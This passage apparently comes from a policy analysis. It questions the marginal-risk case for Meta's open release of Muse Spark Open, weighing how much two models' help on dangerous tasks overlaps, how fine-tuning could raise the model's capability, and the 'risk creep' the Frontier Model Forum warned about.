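Two models with similar scores on dangerous tasks may help with different tasks. For example, one model might give useful help on 30 of 44 tasks and another on 29. If the second helps only with tasks the first can also help with, someone with both models gets help on 30. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on a given task is about 11 per cent (14/44 × 15/44), and someone with both gets help on about 39. Models trained on similar data probably fail on many of the same tasks, so the real number is likely to be nearer 30, but the added risk depends on this overlap as well as the scores. Meta could measure the overlap by checking which tasks only its own model can help with.

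The argument also assumes that Muse Spark Open's capabilities will stay roughly the same. Wang claimed in September that 1.3, which shares its base with Muse Spark Open, was ahead of every Chinese model. If he was right, developers who train Muse Spark Open well could eventually get it to outperform the Chinese models that supposedly make it harmless.

Finally, the argument could lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considers that a good outcome. If they do, Meta's release will help improve the Chinese models that Meta might compare its next release with.
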